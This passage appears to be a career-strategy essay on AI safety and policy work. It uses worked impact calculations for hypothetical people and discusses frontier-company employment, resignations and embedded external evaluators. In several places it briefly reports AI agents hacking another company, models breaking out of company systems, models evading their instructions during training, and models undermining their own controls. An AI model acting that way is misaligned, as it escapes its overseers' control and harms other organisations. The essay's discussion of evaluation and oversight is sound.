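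Ball made a similar move successfully. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *Know Thyself* (2025), he says that about 18 months before he left the White House, he took a large pay cut to leave a career in management and write about AI policy. His newsletter gave employers a public record of his ideas, and his politics suited the administration that hired him. He has since announced that he is joining OpenAI to build a policy team, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*. Many other people may have written newsletters that did not advance their careers.

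Before paying for a two-year degree, the economist could find out whether it would help by applying for five of the jobs it is supposed to lead to. If she gets interviews, she may not need the degree. If she doesn't, she could ask the employers whether they wanted the degree or something it wouldn't give her, such as two years' experience in a regulator's office.

### Comparing three offers

Suppose the economist does get three offers. A nonprofit has created a post for someone to brief state officials privately, a legislator needs an adviser on AI bills, and a regulator wants someone with enough technical knowledge to examine developers' safety reports. In each case, the person she would displace could add 10 elsewhere, so m is 10. This figure and the others are invented.

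| Offer | v | p | n | v − p·n + p·m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New nonprofit post | 40 | 0.2 | 30 | 36 |
| Legislative post | 60 | 1 | 45 | 25 |
| Regulator's technical post | 70 | 0.6 | 30 | 58 |

The last column leaves out *a*, the value of her next option, because the three offers are alternatives to one another. The regulator's post ranks first. If she takes it, she gives up the nonprofit post, so her impact is 58 − 36 = 22.

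The nonprofit's work has less direct impact than the legislator's, but it comes second because it probably wouldn't happen without her. This ranking depends on p being low. If another advocacy group has just lost its funding and its staff are looking for jobs, p for the nonprofit post might be 0.9. Its value would then be 40 − 27 + 9 = 22, less than the legislative post's 25. The two posts are equal when p is 0.75, so she only needs a rough idea of how likely the nonprofit is to find someone else within a few months.

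The regulator's post is worth more than the nonprofit post whatever p is for either of them. Even if the regulator were certain to find someone else, the post would be worth 50, and the nonprofit post can't be worth more than 40. A bigger danger is that the law won't last, since President Trump's December 2025 order on AI policy announced a task force to challenge state AI laws. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a court blocks the law before she starts, and that nobody in the post could then achieve anything. Her expected v falls to 35 and n to 15, so the post is worth 35 − 9 + 6 = 32, less than the nonprofit post's 36. She should prefer the nonprofit if she thinks the chance that a court blocks the law is above about 42%.

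She most needs to know the other finalist's views on AI safety to judge the legislative post. The estimate of 45 applies if those views are similar to hers. If the other finalist would advise the legislator to oppose most safety bills, n might be 5, and the post would be worth 65, more than either of the others. But they might then find another legislator to advise. If they did harm worth 10 there, m would be −10 and the post would be worth 45, which would put it second.

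She can compare the posts this way only because she has all three offers. If she had to turn down the nonprofit before hearing from the regulator, and would have nothing useful to do if the regulator rejected her, she would need at least a 62% chance of getting that post to justify waiting.

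## Careers in technical AI safety

Unlike the economist, who had three offers to compare, most newcomers to technical safety research would be glad of one. According to Transformer, applications to the MATS training programme rose roughly twentyfold over three years, and it is now nearly as hard to get into as Harvard.

Competition for jobs is also strong. One person who left cybersecurity in 2022 to retrain for safety research was usually told in rejection emails that the post had received 400 to 700 applications. Even with 400, the average applicant's chance of getting the job would be 0.25%.

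This exaggerates the competition, because the same people apply for many of the same jobs. Suppose 1,000 people each apply for 30 of a field's 60 vacancies. Each vacancy gets 500 applications on average, but there are only about 17 people per vacancy, and 6% of the applicants will get a job. Many applications may also not be serious. When the same person briefly ran an AI start-up, more than 300 people applied for each job, although the company had never advertised any of the jobs.

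The number of people in training is more worrying. 80,000 Hours estimates that a few dozen people worked full time on risks from advanced AI in 2017, and more than a thousand in 2025. Kairos and Constellation, two organisations that support newcomers, estimate that fellowships will train about 2,000 safety researchers in 2026. Some will go back to a degree or take a second fellowship, but if they all wanted jobs at once, the field might have to double or triple in size to employ them. There doesn't seem to be a public count of vacancies, so we don't know how many won't find jobs.

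### Five kinds of technical work

Suppose Marta, a software engineer at a bank, wants to move into AI safety. Her chance of making a difference depends on the kind of work she chooses. The table gives rough guesses of that chance for a typical job of each kind.

| Work | Would it stay undone without her? | Would someone else do it differently? | Would someone else do it much worse? |
|---|---|---|---|
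| Research | Rarely in a popular area | Often, if she picks the questions | Sometimes, since output varies widely |
| Engineering | Rarely | Seldom, because others set the task | Less often as AI models write more of the code |
| Evaluating models | Often, if few outsiders have access | Yes, in what to test and report | Sometimes |
| Security | Sometimes | Seldom | Often, since it takes two kinds of expertise |
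| Training and managing researchers | Often, by most employers' accounts | Yes, in whom to admit and what they work on | Often |

AI models are taking over the part of engineering that Marta does best. She would be harder to replace in a job where she also had to decide whether an experiment measured the right thing.

Security might suit her better. Security staff at AI companies protect a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, from theft. In *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), 80,000 Hours guesses that this work is useful however responsible the company is, but would not say the same of most other jobs there. Security staff now also have to stop models from breaking out of the company's systems. Benton (2026) recounts in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* how hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, another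 AI company, in 2026. Banks have long had to guard against both outsiders and their own staff, so Marta may already know more about this than many people with a doctorate in machine learning.

### Why managers are scarce when applicants are not

A fast-growing field is bound to be short of experienced people. If AI safety grew at a steady rate between 2017 and 2025, it doubled about every 20 months, and at most about one person in eight had been in the field for five years. If it takes five years to become a good research supervisor, each supervisor has about seven less experienced colleagues, not counting people still trying to enter the field.

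This explains how 500 people can apply for a post while the employer complains it can't find anyone. 80,000 Hours says only a small fraction of applicants typically have what employers want, and that those people tend to get several offers. An employer may struggle to fill a senior post at all, so p, the chance that someone else would take it, is well below 1. For a junior post, p is probably close to 1.

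Suppose an experienced researcher could either do research worth 6 units a year or supervise four newcomers. Each newcomer would do work worth 4 units a year if supervised, and other work worth 1 if not. Supervising them therefore adds 4 × (4 − 1) = 12 units, twice as much as the research. But if the newcomers are good enough to find other work worth 3, supervising them adds only 4, and research would be the better choice. The calculation also assumes that someone will pay four more salaries.

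People can bring management experience from other industries, so the field doesn't have to wait five years for it to develop. If Marta has led a team of eight at the bank, she could apply to manage research projects, where her main task would be to notice when a project is stuck and get it moving. She would need to understand the research well enough to question it, and a few months of part-time study might be enough to show whether she can.

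Founders are scarce for a similar reason. They create jobs for others, but they have to raise money, hire people and choose a research plan. Newcomers have rarely done any of these.

### Is training other people really neglected?

80,000 Hours argues that fieldbuilding, which means recruiting, training and organising people, is one of the most useful and most neglected kinds of work in AI safety. Leaders across the field broadly told the organisation that many people in direct roles should switch to fieldbuilding. For example, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) received thousands of applications for one round of a fellowship but, at the same time, had only a few qualified applicants for a job helping to run it. Kairos and Constellation expect only about 300 people to complete non-research fellowships in 2026, compared with 2,000 researchers.

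These comparisons are less clear than they look. The IAPS example compares all applications for one post with only the qualified applications for another. The fellowship may also have had few applicants whom IAPS considered qualified. Whether 300 trainees is too many or too few depends on how many non-research jobs exist. When a former researcher made a similar case for non-research jobs in 2025, two readers asked for figures on how competitive they were. One suspected they might be just as competitive, because far more people have the skills for them.

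80,000 Hours and many of the leaders it spoke to do fieldbuilding, so they have an interest here. They may still be right about whom they can hire, but employers always want more good applicants.

Its argument about impact rests on BlueDot Impact, whose courses have reached more than 7,000 people. Nearly 1,000 of them now have full-time jobs in AI safety. If the courses made each of those people about 10% more likely to join the field, 80,000 Hours reasons, that is worth nearly 100 careers, from a team of seven. (A thousand people would be most of the field's workforce in 2025, so either the field has grown a great deal since or the two counts define the work differently.)

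The 100 careers are a gain only if the field had room for them. Suppose BlueDot's seven staff have worked at most 35 years in total since 2021, and the 1,000 people have each spent an average of three years in the field so far. If each extra worker adds half a job, the courses have produced 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 3 = 150 extra years of work. This gain would exceed the staff's 35 years as long as the courses made people more than about 2.3% more likely to join. But if each extra worker adds only a tenth of a job, because many applicants are competing for a fixed number of posts, the gain is 30 years, which is less than the staff put in.

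The case for fieldbuilding depends on which people it trains. One more junior researcher mostly adds to the number of people looking for jobs in the field, while one more manager or founder helps the field hire more of them. Training can also open up jobs outside the field. 80,000 Hours gives the example of the Tarbell Fellowship, which trains journalists to cover AI and pays them to work in professional newsrooms, where they don't compete with safety researchers.

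Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, surveyed several hundred people in AI safety, and over 60% named a particular fieldbuilding project as one of the most important reasons they chose their path. This suggests that the projects matter, although some of those people would have entered the field another way. The survey also can't include people who stayed out of the field because of a bad course. 80,000 Hours thinks few people are put off this way, but points out that the most capable people may be the easiest to discourage because they have good alternatives.

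Fieldbuilding also pays less than technical work on average and looks less impressive outside AI safety, so it is easier to move from research into fieldbuilding than to move back. The move can still work out well. The former researcher who made the case for non-research jobs almost turned down a post as co-director of a Cambridge student and research hub, but a year later was managing hiring and programmes at a multi-million-dollar research organisation.

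### Popular and little-worked research

Many researchers work on the same few subjects, while other subjects get little attention. For several years, the most popular was mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model's internal calculations produce its answers. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, told people that the surge of interest was misguided and blamed it on the enthusiasm of Anthropic's leaders and some funders. Researchers who had studied language models for longer complained that newcomers ignored the mainstream literature and kept rediscovering existing methods. Transformer also reports that Google DeepMind decided to scale back some of this work.

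DeepMind's retreat could mean that Marta's work is more valuable, because fewer people may now be working on the subject, or less valuable, because an informed team may have learned that the subject has less to offer. She could read DeepMind's reasons and see whether they apply to the question she has in mind.

A popular subject still has advantages for a beginner, such as courses, published code and people who can tell her when she is wrong. If she spends six months on it and then moves to a less popular one, she will have better skills and probably fewer bad ideas. The danger is that she won't move, because everyone she knows works on the popular subject.

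AI safety has few funders, so their judgments affect which work gets neglected. Between January 2024 and late 2025, Coefficient Giving alone gave more than $205 million to groups working on advanced AI. An idea that its staff find unpromising may go untested for lack of money, even if many people want to try it. If Marta can live on her savings for a year, or persuade a university to pay her, she could test such an idea when most others couldn't.

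Close-knit research communities also leave results unchecked. One group of researchers compared studies of "scheming", in which an AI model secretly pursues its own aims, with the ape language research of 50 years ago, when scientists who badly wanted apes to talk read too much into their signs. The group took the risk of scheming seriously but wanted stronger evidence. Someone trained in another field could make a difference by doing the same job differently. For example, a statistician might contribute more by trying to reproduce the five best-known results, and publishing any failures, than by running a sixth study.

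Even in a large field, the narrower questions may also have hardly anyone studying them. One person in AI policy reckoned that some very important topics had fewer than five people seriously working on them. People who enter a field late often hope to find such a topic, but they should check why more people haven't taken it up.

#### New results and early results

In a crowded field, most good papers publish a result only months before someone else would have. Safety researchers often post their papers online before peer review, partly to avoid being beaten to publication. They would have little reason to worry about this if their nearest rivals were years behind.

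Suppose Marta develops a way to detect when a model is hiding its reasoning, and the method does 12 units of good a year. If another team would have published it four months later, she adds 4 units. If she instead works on something half as useful that nobody else would have done for two years, she adds 12. If she develops a method that was already published in 2015, she adds nothing, except perhaps for people who would never have read the earlier paper.

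A few months can matter much more when there is a deadline. Suppose a company releases one dangerous model a year, at an unpredictable time, and Marta's method would prevent 50 units of harm if it were ready before the release. The release has a one-in-three chance of falling within her four-month lead, so the lead is worth about 17 units on average, on top of the 4.

Some evidence is also lost if nobody collects it at the time. A researcher who watches a model during training can see it try to get round its instructions and find out what prompted it. A year later, the company may have deleted the records or changed the model, and then even a talented researcher could not reconstruct what happened. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the finished model could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, which arose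 much earlier in development. A researcher who does this work contributes something nobody could add later, but it requires access to the company.

### Joining a frontier company

That access is one of the main reasons to join a frontier company, and whether safety-minded people should do so is the field's most bitter argument about careers. Suppose one of the companies offers Marta a place on a safety team. She might do better safety work than she could elsewhere and influence the company's decisions. She might also speed up AI development, and her presence might make the company look more trustworthy than it is. So:

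impact = safety work + influence − faster development − legitimacy + m − a

As before, m is what the person she displaces would add elsewhere, and *a* is the value of her own next option. The other four terms are differences between the world where she joins and the world where she doesn't. With invented numbers, they might look like this:

| | If the post would stay empty | If the next-best candidate would take it |
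|---|---|---|
| Safety work | +12 | +4 |
| Influence on decisions | +2 | +1 |
| Faster AI development | −6 | −1 |
| Legitimacy | −2 | 0 |
| Total | +6 | +4 |

If her alternative is work worth 5 at a nonprofit, she should join the company when the post would otherwise stay empty. If someone else would otherwise take the post, she should join only if that person would do work worth more than 1 elsewhere.

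People can easily bias this calculation without noticing. Those who want to join tend to count all of their safety work but discount the harm, on the grounds that someone else would have caused it anyway. Marta would then add the 12 and 2 from the first column and subtract only the 1 from the second, for a total of 13. Her critics can make the opposite mistake and get −3 by counting all of the harm and only the extra benefit. Both calculations are inconsistent, because a replacement who would do most of the harm would also do much of the good.

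80,000 Hours doubts that being replaceable is much of an excuse for doing harmful work. The companies pay high salaries and hire quickly, which suggests that they are short of talent, so an extra worker probably does increase the amount of work that gets done. An offer is also some evidence that you would do the job better than the next person, and so do more harm if the job is harmful.

#### The four parts

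Marta's safety work would benefit from stronger models, more computing power and better-informed colleagues. But company staff told Transformer that access varies, and some have little more than academics do. She may also have to keep what she learns to herself. A former OpenAI employee described an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who checked papers for anything unflattering. He said this affected which projects people were willing to start. *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, a post that argues against joining such a company, says a binding agreement might stop a researcher from taking an important safety discovery elsewhere. It also says one more researcher is unlikely to improve the odds much.

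The record on influence is mixed. In 2023 Anthropic published a policy on what safeguards more capable models would need. OpenAI and Google DeepMind produced similar policies within about a year, and 80,000 Hours thinks Anthropic's policy influenced theirs. In spring 2024, however, several senior safety staff left OpenAI, which had reportedly not given their team the computing power it had publicly promised. OpenAI then dissolved the team. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies signed a letter calling for tools to slow down automated AI development (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training that summer to investigate incidents, partly because of the growing concern, but OpenAI began training a much more powerful model on 28 August.

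Some jobs offer influence as part of the work. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) described his new role as helping to design the character of Claude, Anthropic's model. Two equally skilled people could make very different choices in such a job. 80,000 Hours thinks that in most other jobs, the hope of changing the company from within should be a bonus, not a big reason to join.

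Even good safety work can speed up AI development, because models that do what people ask sell better. Reinforcement learning from human feedback improved safety and sped up development. 80,000 Hours guesses that much of this research still reduces risk overall, but advises against any job where a main effect is to bring the most powerful systems closer. It adds that faster development isn't always bad. If everyone slows down now while computer chips keep improving, progress could be more sudden later. A careful company that stays ahead may also keep a careless one from taking the lead.

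Shaya Zarkesh, who led Anthropic's internal research infrastructure team, rejects the last of these points. He left in 2026 and published an open letter to his former colleagues on 1 December. According to *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Says the Lab's 'Only We Can Do AI Safely' Stance* (Faisal, 2026), Zarkesh thinks Anthropic has accelerated the race and made it harder for companies to cooperate by believing that only it would take the right precautions, which any company can believe about itself.

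The legitimacy that a new hire lends a company is the hardest part to estimate. If a respected researcher joins, politicians may conclude that the company has safety under control. One unknown engineer lends very little legitimacy, but a thousand of them, or one famous professor, may lend a lot. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, argues more broadly that the whole effective altruism movement has grown too close to the companies.

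#### What has to be true

Marta's total is positive only if the company uses her findings or lets her publish them, and those findings reduce risk by more than her work increases it. To justify joining, she also has to do more good there than she would in her best job elsewhere. In the example where the post would stay empty, joining comes out ahead of the nonprofit by 1. If the harm from faster development were 8 instead of 6, she should go to the nonprofit.

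How much good Marta's work can do depends largely on how hard the safety problem is. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thinks that Anthropic looks great if the problem is difficult but within reach of its methods, and that things look grim for everyone if it is much harder. In the first case, Marta's work could help solve the problem. In the second, she might be helping to build something that nobody can control, although safety research could still produce the evidence that persuades people to stop.

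80,000 Hours thinks that safety, security and some governance jobs at these companies may be among the most useful anywhere, and that most other jobs there are best avoided unless you trust the leadership enough to feel "awesome" about helping the company succeed. It last substantially updated this advice in August 2024, before the companies used their models to do much of their research, so its view of which jobs speed up AI progress may be out of date. It also discloses that its largest funder, Coefficient Giving, was co-founded by someone who is married to Anthropic's president.

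It recommends that people who do join keep friends outside the company, save enough to be able to leave, and watch for changes in the job. Some companies have reportedly encouraged applicants for safety jobs to try out for other roles. Shares that employees receive only after a certain time can also make it hard to leave. Before she starts, Marta could decide what would make her resign, tell two friends, and ask them to hold her to it.

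#### Leaving, staying and Bengio's appeal

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of researching how to train models there and at OpenAI. He said that neither company was acting responsibly. He had not been doing safety work, so none was lost when he left, and his replacement will probably train models about as well. Nearly all of his impact came from the announcement. *The AI safety vibe shift* (Newton, 2026) reports that it drew 159 million views. According to *Good people refuse to do bad things* (Antonin, 2026), Coxon left two months before he would have received his shares. Leaving then made it harder to dismiss him as self-interested.

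A result like that is a poor basis for a career plan, because the next person to resign can't count on the same attention and part of the reaction came from colleagues who stayed. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said publicly that Coxon was right about the danger and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at above 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but didn't yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote in a personal capacity that commercial pressure and fear of less responsible rivals kept the companies building.

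David Robinson's case is different because his job was safety. He led the writing of safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches and resigned after three and a half years, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He argued in *The Atlantic* that the company's culture was broken and that the rush from launch to launch left too little room for care. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him as saying that learning by trial and error "guarantees periodic failures", and reports his view that these failures grow as systems become more capable. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

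If someone less careful writes the next report, Robinson's departure does harm that Coxon's didn't. But if the reports mainly reassured the public about launches that would have gone ahead anyway, his leaving does little harm and may even help. Robinson was in a better position than most to know how much the reports mattered.

On 8 October the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped make modern AI possible, asked safety-minded staff to leave the frontier companies. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) concedes that insiders have far more information and resources than the public. But he argues that their safety work isn't slowing a dangerous race enough, and sometimes conflicts with the companies' aim of making the next model easier to ship. He admits that he used to believe whatever let him continue research he loved. He also wants to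 hire such staff for his nonprofit, LawZero, to which Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million.

The companies' leaders acknowledge the danger. Bengio says that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic gave speeches very like his own to the UN Security Council. They keep building more powerful AI anyway, arguing that a less careful rival would otherwise build it first. Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team in August, says many safety researchers feel caught in the same way, because less conscientious people will replace them if they stop, but they may take part in enormous harm if they continue.

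That argument is about one person leaving at a time, but Bengio is writing to all of them. A company can replace one member of a 20-person safety team in a few months. If all 20 left together, rebuilding the team might take two years, and the company would have to either delay its models or release them with less checking. Someone who expects a delay should try to organise a joint departure, while someone who expects less checking should ask colleagues to stay. The pauses in the summer of 2026 suggest that companies will sometimes delay, but the companies that paused still had their safety teams to raise the alarm.

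80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?*, a page for employees of frontier AI companies, warns that their influence may soon disappear. It gives examples of people who used that influence in different ways. Some OpenAI employees raised concerns about the company's political activities and got clarifications and commitments. Jade Leung left OpenAI and is now chief technology officer of Britain's AI Security Institute.

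### Outsiders inside the companies

Benton went to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. He thinks politicians won't restrain AI while nobody outside the AI companies can see what is happening inside them. Until 2026, moving to METR would have meant giving up most of the access he had at Anthropic, but evaluators have since begun to work inside the companies without being employed by them.

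| Evaluator and company | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, with access much like an employee's | Anthropic can't veto reports but can require narrow redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, within an agreed scope | Apollo can explain publicly what limits it worked under |
| Transluce at OpenAI | On site for six weeks, to review OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour | Transluce will share its findings with the public as well as the company |

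Anthropic described its arrangement in *An update on independent evaluators* in October 2026. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and also included METR and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. All four evaluators publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

The differences in access affect what each evaluator can find. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team that will follow models through training, testing and use inside OpenAI to see whether they try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. The team could therefore catch something that only happens halfway through training. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the narrower task of judging how well OpenAI's existing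 tests detect behaviour such as deception. That might take less time and improve every later test, but it is less likely to uncover a problem nobody had thought of.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees, but praises the choice of evaluators and points out that nobody was forcing OpenAI to let them in. The evaluators' right to describe the limits of their work may be as useful as the access, because if Apollo finds nothing and can say which records it never saw, readers will know how much that result should reassure them.

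Redactions are harder to judge. Most of the evidence was missing from METR's October assessment of Anthropic, so readers had to trust METR, and anyone who damaged METR's reputation for independence would also make the assessment less credible. OpenAI's rules therefore cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. Marta should ask about such rules before she joins a company if she plans to become an evaluator later. 80,000 Hours warns that evaluators and governments may be wary of former employees, especially those who still own shares.

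If the company caps the team at six, a seventh evaluator could join only by replacing someone. Marta might add more by negotiating better terms for the six already there. Suppose each of them finds ten problems and can publish half, so the public learns of 30. A seventh evaluator, if the company allowed one, would add five, while a negotiator who raised the published share to 80% would add 18. The company can still fix the unpublished problems, but outsiders can't check that it did.
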